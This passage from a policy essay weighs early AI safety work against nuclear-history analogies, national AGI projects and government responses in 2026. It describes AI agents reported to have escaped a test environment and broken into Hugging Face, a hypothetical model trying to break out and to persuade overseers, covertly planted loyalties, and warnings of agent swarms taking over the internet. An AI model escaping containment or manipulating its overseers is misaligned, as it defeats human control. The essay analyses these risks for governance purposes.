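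The race with Germany also created a new danger. In late 1942, after achieving a chain reaction in a reactor, the American scientists began to fear that Germany had done so years earlier and might use radioactive material to poison Allied food supplies. By mid-1943 some of them were working out how to make such a weapon themselves, including which substances the body would absorb most easily. They stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try it.

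Ord uses this episode to challenge Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance of rivals' capabilities never makes a race more dangerous. Ignorance of German progress led the Americans to work on another dangerous weapon. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team has accurate beliefs about how capable its rivals are likely to be, but frightened people may assume the worst. The episode does not show that the race made anyone more careful about safety.

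### How far the comparison applies to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because the differences help show which policies will not carry over. The same approach can test the case for early safety work.

Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments developed and controlled nuclear weapons. At a February 2026 roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), more than 60 specialists noted that private control limits the government's direct influence over how AI develops. But companies sell early versions of their systems to millions of people, so outsiders can discover faults that a secret project might miss. This weakens the case for doing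 most of the safety work far in advance. A national project that ended public releases would lose this outside testing.

AI is also a general-purpose technology. Engineers could define a safe bomb quite narrowly, and still took decades to install adequate safeguards. An AI model may write software, advise a doctor and control other programs, and each use can fail in its own way. Hatz describes proposals to make developers show that risks stay below fixed limits, as nuclear operators do. Agreeing on those limits and testing against them would take longer for a system with so many uses. This strengthens the case for starting safety work early, especially on standards and testing methods.

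The behaviour of AI systems is much harder to predict from theory. Teller's group could put an upper limit on a reaction that nobody had measured, because they understood how hot gases lose energy. AI developers have no comparable theory for working out the worst that a new model might do, so they have to learn by experiment and need more time with each model before they deploy it. This weakens the case for very early theory, as does Amodei's point about studying recent models, but it strengthens the case for having tests, trained staff and computing power ready before a crash programme begins.

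Software is easier to steal than a bomb. A thief who copies the weights of an AI model, the numbers it learned in training, has a working system, while a spy who copied the plans for a bomb still needed uranium or plutonium. Ord uses the failure of secrecy at Los Alamos to argue against postponing AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. According to Hatz, Ord expects that even with the same level of security, important ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. A leading project therefore could not count on a long, safe pause to finish safety work. Of all the differences, the ease of theft gives the clearest support for starting early.

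AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. The bombing persuaded governments that nuclear weapons needed special controls, and the United Nations set up an atomic energy commission within months. There is less agreement about the risks of AI. Without a shared shock, fewer governments will insist on safety late in AI's development, so more of the safety work depends on people who start before the danger is obvious.

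Hatz describes a model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues in which more safety research can increase the total risk of a race, because competitors respond by deploying less mature systems sooner. The same could happen if a company treated a new way of monitoring its AI models as a reason to release them before it understood them. Early safety research helps most when developers have already agreed which tests a system must pass before they use it.

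## Safety research inside a government AI project

In a national project, the government would direct AGI development and pool AI companies' staff and compute. It could order a long pause that no single company would risk, but it could also skip precautions without outsiders finding out.

### Secrecy and outside checks

Independent researchers can find faults in today's AI models because companies let them use the models. Companies have also asked outside groups such as METR to test frontier models. Classifying the models would end most of this work. The government could give some researchers security clearances, but it would choose which ones, and those researchers could not publish their findings for others to check. The physicists who calculated whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere worked under the same limits.

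According to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), competing AI companies have reasons to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Merging the companies into one project would remove most of those reasons. It would also leave fewer outside experts who could detect a secret loyalty, where someone has covertly trained a model to serve one person or group.

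Secrecy can also help safety by making it harder for a rival to steal the leading project's models and erase its lead. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights.

Forethought's researchers think a single project would be harder to steal from but would attract more serious attacks, perhaps sooner. They also think the government could protect several companies without merging them. If so, the danger of theft is a better argument for state help with security than for a national project.

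The government could also classify only part of the work. If it kept the weights and training methods secret but published its safety tests, outside researchers could still improve those tests. Officials might resist publishing even the tests, because a detailed account of how a model fails can reveal what it is able to do.

### Ending the domestic race

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues that a company that fears losing to a competitor has a reason to shorten its safety tests. His argument appears in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He observes that companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave external testers a few days or weeks. He acknowledges that better testing methods may explain some of the change. But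 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if other developers did.

A national project could apply one set of limits to all American frontier development, so no company would lose business by obeying them. In the race model, cutting the number of teams usually lowers the chance of disaster. Forethought's researchers expect a smaller benefit, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies without a national project.

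Forethought suggests alternatives to a national project, such as having a central body approve the training of much more capable models while the companies stay independent. This might provide much of the safety benefit without giving one project so much power, but it needs a government willing to regulate. In September 2026, the US vice-president said that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). For now, the alternative to a national project is more lightly regulated than the one Forethought suggested.

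### Spending a lead on caution

Pooling compute might put the United States far enough ahead of China to slow down at the most dangerous stage. Suppose American companies are three years from AGI, Chinese developers are nine months behind them, and pooling makes American development 1.5 times as fast. That is slightly less than the speed-up formula gives for a developer with four or five times its present compute.

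| Case | US could reach AGI in | China reaches AGI in | US lead | Longest the US could take without finishing second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country pools | 3 years | 3 years 9 months | 9 months | 3 years 9 months |
| Only the US pools | 2 years | 3 years 9 months | 21 months | 3 years 9 months |
| Both pool and speed up equally | 2 years | 2 years 6 months | 6 months | 2 years 6 months |

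Even if China does not respond, pooling gives American safety researchers no extra time in total, but it moves more of their time to the end, when they can study models close to AGI. If Amodei is right that safety research on recent models achieves the most, this is a gain. But if China responds with an equal speed-up, the American lead shrinks and researchers lose 15 months. In this example, pooling increases the lead only if China speeds up by a factor of less than about 1.36.

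China may not manage that, because its developers have fewer advanced chips. The American project could also be slower than expected, since a large bureaucracy may suppress good ideas. A lead gives safety research more time only if the government is willing to slow down and let the lead shrink. Forethought's researchers warn that leaders who justified a national project as a way to beat China could find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead.

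Their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field estimate. Someone who thinks the danger is much greater could accept most of their reasoning and still favour a national project, if it were likely to pause when necessary.

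### Sabotage by rival states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, mainly because a rival state might attack it before it finished. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper.

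Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that China would have a reason to sabotage an American project to build superintelligence. If the United States lost control of the superintelligence, China would be in danger along with everyone else. If the United States kept control, it could gain weapons that China could not counter. The United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other.

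An attacker could start by spying, then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the computers that run a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at the building. Satellites would easily find a desert compound full of AI chips. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that putting the chips deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre. The total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

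Some people think the threat of sabotage could postpone superintelligence, which would give safety researchers more time. But covert sabotage could make a model less safe. Training runs vary even when nobody interferes, which makes an attack easier to hide. If a model started behaving strangely, its safety team might not be able to tell whether the training method or a foreign agent was responsible.

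Leaving AI to private companies would not remove this threat of attack. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the largest companies' efforts as AI Manhattan Projects too, and a private data centre is no harder to attack. But a national project would make the wish for military dominance more obvious. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Brundage, emphasises that the danger of an attack depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right.

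Mueller considers three ways to avert an attack: making it harder, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival. Threatening to retaliate is a weak deterrent against secret sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to blame. Reassurance could mean letting inspectors confirm that a data centre runs only consumer services, but a government that wanted total secrecy would find this hard to accept.

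Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, argues that fast development could make war less likely, because a long period of uncertainty gives states more chances to misjudge each other. Her argument depends on rivals being able to see some of each other's progress. A secret crash programme would be fast but would hide that progress, so her essay offers little support for one.

### Seven safety features for a national project

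In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven ways to make a centralised US AGI project safer if one happens, without taking a position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development. Most of the proposals are modelled on existing institutions.

| Feature | What the project would do | Example it could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Report dangerous capabilities quickly to its leaders, and protect staff who raise concerns | The US emergency system for urgent intelligence, created in 1959 |
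| Pause protocols | Let staff or the president stop a training run, and require evidence of safety at fixed stages | Toyota's rule that any worker can stop the production line |
| Board oversight | Give civilian technical experts legal power to block unsafe steps | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have one team check the safety work and another estimate the remaining risk | Special inspectors general, such as the one for Afghan reconstruction |
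| Geopolitics division | Track rivals' progress and prepare for crises such as stolen weights or a threat of war | The Pentagon's former Office of Net Assessment |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries are obeying a treaty on AI | Joint US–Soviet work on detecting nuclear tests in 1988 |
| Automated research plan | Limit how far AI can speed up its own development, and plan its use in safety research | None |

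Hastings-Woodhouse drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can follow up on unexpected answers. The paper does not include the number of interviews, the experts' names, the questions or the method of analysis, so readers cannot tell how many experts supported a particular feature or whether any objected.

The pause protocol shows how several features would work together. Suppose an engineer sees a model in training try to break out of its test environment. The engineer tells a designated colleague, who stops the run at once. This colleague has no contact with the model, so the model cannot persuade them to let the run continue. Within an hour the engineer sends an explanation to the audit and risk teams. If the teams find the threat credible, it goes to the board and a senior official within several more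 hours. Training resumes only if a large majority of the board agrees.

The board would also vote before training began, after the first stage of training, before staff used the model, and before the model received more access to data or computers. Each time, the burden of proof would be on the developers, who would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe.

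Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody could yet write a complete safety case for models far more advanced than those of 2025. A project that followed the rules would therefore probably have to pause. In the model that compares the speeds of development and safety research, the rules would lower *a*, the speed-up in development. But a government that had started the project to beat China might well refuse to pause.

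This is why the board would need powers from Congress. In 1945 the committee advising on the use of the atomic bomb had a panel of four physicists, but they were not full members and nobody had to follow their advice. The closest existing body to an AI board is probably the Super Intelligence Force. The four officials named to lead it run national intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon research and the federal personnel office, according to RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026). These officials would need specialists to help them judge a safety case.

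Automated research would make the board's work even harder. If AI made development 30 times as fast, a board that met monthly would have to review about two and a half years of progress at each meeting. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that human oversight might take 30 times as many hours, and therefore wants a firm limit on the speed-up.

The geopolitics division would try to avoid repeating a mistake of the atomic bomb programme, whose leaders overestimated German progress. It would be separate from the teams building AGI, which might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify moving faster. The verification project could also work outside the secret core, perhaps with other countries, because all sides benefit from reliable ways to check a treaty. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal's estimate that about 18 months of concerted work could produce convincing prototypes of chips that block forbidden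 computations.

Some of these features would be useful even without a national project. A company could give its engineers the power to stop a training run, and a government laboratory could start working on verification now. Forethought's researchers also prefer work that would help whether there is one project or several.

### Testing and reliability in the US military

Commanders want weapons that work, which gives the military a practical reason to fund some kinds of safety research. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, announced in 2017, looked for ways to check machines that continue learning after they enter service. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, a programme announced in 2019, developed defences against inputs designed to fool a model. In 2018 DARPA promised more than $2 billion over several years for AI research, including work on robustness and security. Much of that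 money was for new algorithms and military uses, so the total is only an upper limit on the safety spending.

This research covers only part of what AGI safety requires. It mainly helps a system do its assigned task when conditions change or an enemy interferes. AGI researchers also worry about a system that works well but pursues the wrong goal. More military funding could therefore speed up some safety research a great deal without speeding up the rest.

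The military also needs to test what it buys. Congress requires the Pentagon to have an independent Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which judges whether major weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. That meant eliminating nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order also halted the office's work at the research institute that supported it.

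Hegseth said the Pentagon's independent test office did redundant work that made it harder to deploy weapons quickly, and that the staff cuts there would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). That is about 1% of what the Pentagon later requested for the AI Arsenal.

In June 2026 GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Oversight fell furthest short in projects that use a faster route to get weapons into service. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of these projects, but by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110, according to Military Times (2026).

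These figures cover all weapons, and many of the projects may contain no AI. They are still evidence for claim 4, that safety work does not speed up as much as development, because the Pentagon reduced independent testing while asking for far more money for AI. Its January 2026 AI strategy also calls for systems whose parts it can replace "at commercial velocity" (quoted in Singh, 2026, *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*). The faster the military replaces models, the less time it has to test each one.

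### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under rules written for government customers. That September it insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to its court petition as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

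Anthropic considered both uses unsafe. The Pentagon argued that a private supplier should not decide how the military uses technology it has bought, so long as the use is lawful. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and in March the Pentagon gave it formal notice under two laws. The government had previously reserved the supply-chain risk label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

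Two courts then ruled differently. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation under one of the laws. The government had argued that Anthropic might keep hidden access to Claude after delivery, and that its hostility in the press made it untrustworthy. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin found Anthropic had no such access and that officials had wanted to punish it for criticising them. She also noted that, days before calling the company a risk, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its technology.

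On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. That law covers manipulation of a system by "any person", while the law in the California case concerns adversaries, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military needed. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but thought its motives did not matter under this law.

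The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts. It does not ban Claude from the rest of the government, and Lin's order still blocks the broader designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

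The dispute is over how people may use a model, whereas much AGI safety research studies how a model might act against people's wishes. But developers often make models safer by training them to refuse certain requests, and the appeals court treated such restrictions as a possible supply-chain risk. A company that wants military contracts may therefore train its models to refuse fewer requests. The Pentagon's worry is also reasonable, since a model that unexpectedly refused a lawful order during a battle could endanger soldiers.

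In a national project, no company could refuse, so any objection would have to come from inside. Hastings-Woodhouse's board could block a technically unsafe model, but it would have no authority over how the government used AI for strategic purposes, so it could not stop a model from carrying out mass surveillance as its operators intended.

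## Whether warning governments helps or starts the race

A government will start a national AI project only if it thinks powerful AI is within reach, and people who want it to be careful may be the ones who convince it. They warn that the technology is dangerous and coming soon, hoping for rules and safety research, but a defence ministry can conclude from the same warning that the technology is worth having and nearly ready.

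The all-pay auction can show how a warning might work in either direction. The auction set a programme's chance of success (p), its value (V) and the feared harm from a rival (L) against its cost (B). Let K be the harm that building the technology would cause and that the government could prevent by holding back. It funds the programme if

p(V + L − K) > B

Suppose V is 10, L is 5, B is 2 and K is 0, and officials put p at 10%. The left side is 1.5, so they do nothing. If a warning that the technology is close makes them raise p to 30%, the left side becomes 4.5 and they go ahead. If the same warning also convinces them that K is 9, the left side is 1.8 and they hold back.

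But a government that expects its rival to build the technology anyway can't prevent much harm by holding back, so it will treat K as close to zero and may still race even if it accepts everything in the warning.

### Szilárd's secrecy and his letter

Leó Szilárd spent 12 years trying to influence what governments did about the atomic bomb. In September 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission, he realised that a nuclear reaction might sustain itself if each neutron that set it off released more than one new neutron. He patented the idea in Britain in 1934 and asked the government to keep the patent secret.

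Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, discussed Szilárd's patent with Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014). He thinks Szilárd wanted military and technical officials to examine the idea and pay for experiments, but they didn't. Nobody knew of a reaction that behaved this way, and Wellerstein thinks there was no good reason at the time to believe the idea would work.

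In a study for MIRI, published in 2015, Grace examined whether Szilárd had foreseen the danger and reduced it. MIRI's *New report* lists the conclusions and notes that nobody had independently vetted them. Grace was less sure than Wellerstein what the patent was for, but concluded that it neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military.

Szilárd had more success in 1939, when he heard about fission and asked physicists in several countries not to publish anything about chain reactions. Those in the United States, Britain and Denmark agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused. He published a paper reporting that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons (the modern figure is 2.5) and that a chain reaction seemed possible. According to Grace, this paper led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

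A ban on publication is fragile because one refusal can defeat it. If ten groups could each publish a result, and each has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all ten do so is about 35%. Even so, Grace thinks Szilárd's campaign probably slowed the German project, though that project was so far behind for other reasons that the delay may not have mattered. Wellerstein considers the campaign Szilárd's most important contribution. The campaign led physicists to review papers for security before publication, and the Manhattan Project later absorbed that system into its own secrecy.

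The letter to Roosevelt is more famous but probably did less. Grace concludes that it led to the government's uranium committee, which does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. Wellerstein doubts the bomb would have come any later without the letter. The navy's research laboratory was already looking into fission, and he suspects some part of the government would soon have set up a similar committee.

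The MAUD report, which estimated how much uranium a bomb would need and how long it would take to build, had much more effect than general warnings did. Someone who fears starting a race should therefore worry more about publishing a workable plan than about giving a general warning.

Scientists had less success when they asked for restraint. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, summarises a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis on these attempts. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project, hoping to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt seemed to agree, but a month later he and Churchill resolved to keep the project secret and put Bohr under surveillance. In July 1945 Szilárd and about 70 other scientists signed a petition to limit the bomb's use against Japan, but the petition probably never reached President Truman.

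Burja and Lerangis conclude that experts can't reliably affect such decisions unless they make the decisions themselves. Langosco isn't fully convinced, and a reader gave two counterexamples, the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The reader suggested that the scientists' advice in those cases was closer to what governments wanted. Bohr, by contrast, asked two wartime leaders to give up a secret they valued. Any AI researcher who asks a government to slow down for safety should expect the same difficulty if officials think they are winning.

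### Races against rivals who were not racing

A warning is more likely to start a race if it includes a claim about a rival, and that claim may be wrong. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) argues that this happened with the atomic bomb. Germany had decided against a full programme by 1942, so the Americans were racing alone. Belfield thinks scientists' support for the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, because the cost would have been hard to justify in peacetime. He speculates that if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, countries might have found it easier to agree on controls.

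Wellerstein's account of the letter does not refute this, because scientists also wrote the MAUD report, lobbied for it in Washington and built the bomb. But the account does mean that Szilárd and Einstein bear less of the responsibility than Belfield implies by calling the episode the "tragedy" of their letter.

Belfield's other main case is the "missile gap". In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, the Gaither Report warned US leaders that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. The air force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred of these missiles by 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, worked 70-hour weeks on how to prevent a surprise attack. He didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect a pension.

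In June 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, while the United States had about 40. Belfield thinks the mistake brought the American build-up forward by around five years.

In 1939 these people knew that German chemists had discovered fission, but they had no good information about what the German army was doing with it. In 1957 the Soviet Union had successfully tested a long-range missile while American tests were failing, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was lying about how many missiles it was producing. One reader accused Belfield of hindsight, arguing that a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been terrible enough to justify acting on even a small chance of it. Belfield agreed that the decisions of 1939–42 and 1957–59 were defensible.

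A rough calculation supports the reader. Let g be the chance that the rival is racing. If it is, racing prevents the harm L. If it isn't, racing does the avoidable harm K. Racing makes sense if

gL > (1 − g)K, or g > K/(K + L)

If a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been ten times as bad as building the bomb needlessly, a 9% chance that Germany was racing was enough to justify building it. For AGI the threshold could be much higher, because a country that builds it in a hurry might lose control of it. If racing needlessly would be as bad as letting a rival get AGI first, the government should race only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be racing. Belfield fears that people will support a race to AGI once they see even a 10% chance of an opponent getting there first.

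The participants are easier to criticise for what they did later. By the autumn of 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat had learned that there was no German bomb programme to deter, and he left the Manhattan Project. According to Ellsberg, he was the only scientist to resign over this, and officials threatened to deport him if he revealed his reasons. Another reader pointed out that Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos could have known what he knew. In the 1950s, US army and navy analysts doubted the missile gap, but their superiors largely discounted their doubts, and American missile production did not slow when the new estimate came out.

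Belfield chose these cases as a caution, and they don't establish that governments usually overestimate their rivals. He notes that the United States expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build its first atomic bomb, and it took four. Still, the cases give good reason to check a rival's progress before a crash programme starts and while it is running.

### Whether to tell governments about AGI

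In 2013, a friend of Tomasik's worried that publicity about an AI arms race would make governments start one sooner. Tomasik thought this risk was small, for several reasons. Films had already made powerful AI a familiar idea, so silence would hide little. Governments could not design ways to verify an agreement without knowing what technology it covered. They were also more likely to cooperate if they began thinking about AGI decades ahead, since a country that waited for negotiations would not fall far behind. If publicity proved dangerous, campaigners could promote international cooperation for other reasons, without mentioning AI.

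The argument about time was good in 2013, when AGI seemed distant and most AI research was public, but it is much weaker in 2026. A government that thinks AGI is three years away has less time to negotiate and more to lose if the talks fail.

Levin and Maas argued that open measurement of progress towards AGI would be better than leaving governments to guess in secret. The missile gap supports their argument, because US officials classified the corrected estimate of 1961 above top secret, which made it harder for outsiders to challenge the myth of a Soviet lead. An accurate public measure of AI progress should help to prevent races that are premature or based on a false belief about a rival. But it might also start a race, because every government could see when a large project would greatly shorten the time to AGI.

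Mark Beall, who used to work at the Pentagon, thinks silence about AGI has already done harm. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), he said some people in AI safety had treated talking to Washington about AGI as an "info hazard" (information that could be dangerous to share). He called this an "unfortunate choice" that left many officials unaware that AGI might come soon. He wanted the government to fund alignment research on the scale of the Manhattan Project and to seek a "grand bargain" with China.

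In the same speech, Beall called for the military to adopt AI much faster, for more power stations and data centres, and for plans to nationalise AGI development if necessary. He sees these as parts of one strategy, but a government can choose the parts it likes. By 2026 the Pentagon had requested tens of billions of dollars for data centres and nothing comparable for alignment.

The opposite criticism is that safety advocates have talked too much. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that they helped create the companies they now fear. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind (now part of Google), met its founder at an event held by MIRI. Two of OpenAI's founders signed an open letter on AI safety a few months before starting the company. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.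 Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leading advocates whether their campaign might inspire people to build AI faster, and both thought it entirely plausible.

He predicted that advocates would now repeat the mistake with governments. If they convinced the US government that AI was too powerful to leave to companies, the government would fund military research on it, as he says it has done with every important technology for a century.

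The evidence about the companies is fairly strong, at least on who met whom and who paid. How much later modern AI would have arrived without these companies is harder to estimate, because there is so much money to be made from it. Landau-Taylor himself notes that he had expected a race between states, but the race that followed was between American companies seeking profit.

Technology companies, as well as safety advocates, were telling Washington about a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this message through years of company lobbying. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American companies could put them behind Chinese ones. The day after attending President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War." Some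 of these executives may have believed what they said, but they also wanted contracts and lighter regulation. If every safety advocate had kept quiet, officials would still have heard that AI was powerful and that China was close behind, but they would have heard less about the danger.

### The warnings of 2026

In 2026, the warnings came from the people building AI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help slow the automation of AI development, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

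On 12 September Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps, beginning with independent evaluators inside each company. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was right but the details needed work.

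Amodei's essay also warned that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. This warning might interest military planners, who could read it as the description of a weapon.

Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI wins", though he conceded that the government could add guardrails, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. Troy Meink, the air force secretary, told Politico that AI was a race the United States must not lose, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava. On 23 September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI official, said slowing down would be "unilateral disarmament". MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports his claim that up to two million people a week were using the department's AI platform, compared with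 about 80,000 who used any AI before it.

A government that sets K close to zero can be expected to reply "unilateral disarmament." Stanley accepted that AI had risks but did not think American restraint would remove them.

The Chinese government used different language, with a foreign ministry spokesman calling for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" (Rediff, *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance*, 2026). In November, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warned in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that AI might develop unintended goals during an intelligence explosion and could even threaten human survival.

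Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament on 30 November that AI was at a tipping point. He wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its summit in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails for the compact, and the table lists them with other responses to the risk.

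| Response | What it does or would do | Would it slow development? |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, 23 September | Pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place | Yes, if Congress passed it |
| White House accord, 29 September | Commits six technology companies to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Not directly, and nobody can enforce it |
| US–China hotline, September | Lets the two governments report AI incidents to each other | No |
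| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September | Updates the list of risks and recommends safeguards | Not directly |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks, and AI that serves the public | Not as proposed |

Nearly all of these count as restraint, but only Sanders's bill would limit the speed of AI development. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that the accord's measures could later become law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's current terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves.

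The American statements sound like racing, but no new money has followed them. The Pentagon requested the AI Arsenal in April, before Anthropic's first call for a slowdown in June, so the warnings of 2026 can't have caused that request. They haven't persuaded Congress to approve it either. The Super Intelligence Force could still recommend something larger in February. So far, the year's events are evidence against the simple form of the worry, that a credible warning makes a government spend more. Officials who already believed in the race repeated that belief, and they had probably learned more about feasibility from AI products than they could from any essay.

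Britain has less to lose from restraint than the United States, because American companies own the leading models. It also spends more on studying the danger. The Associated Press puts the annual budget of the American government's AI safety centre at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's.

China's position is harder to interpret. *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative*, an editorial in the state newspaper Global Times, accuses American companies of using talk of risk to keep out competitors, and politicians of using it to justify export controls. Qing Yuan's essay also criticizes the controls. China would gain from cooperation that loosened them, so its officials have a reason to call for cooperation whether or not they fear losing control of AI.

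Even so, the warning in Qiushi may matter more than the American statements. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute, in which two countries decide whether to race. In one case, the leader would pause, but the country behind would use the pause to catch up. In the model, taking chips away from the second country doesn't solve this, but the problem ends when that country comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm. A Chinese official who takes Qing Yuan's warning seriously has moved toward that belief.

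In the same model, a larger prize for the winner leaves less room for an agreement, which suggests that Trump's phrase does harm. Amodei has not entirely given up the race either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he supports keeping the export controls. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that he wants America to slow down only as far as its lead allows.

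### Safety work that does not advertise AI

Some early safety work gives a government no new reason to think AGI is close. Early arms control research similarly did not make missiles more attractive, because governments already knew that they worked. In 1960 and 1961, scholars around a joint Harvard–MIT seminar wrote several of the field's founding works. Many members of the seminar went into government and later contributed to the first nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972.

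Methods for checking compliance with an AI agreement are a modern equivalent. In 1963 governments banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they could not detect them from a distance. AI training is more like an underground test, since a data centre training a new model looks from outside much like one answering users' questions. Engineers can work on this problem without predicting when AGI will arrive.

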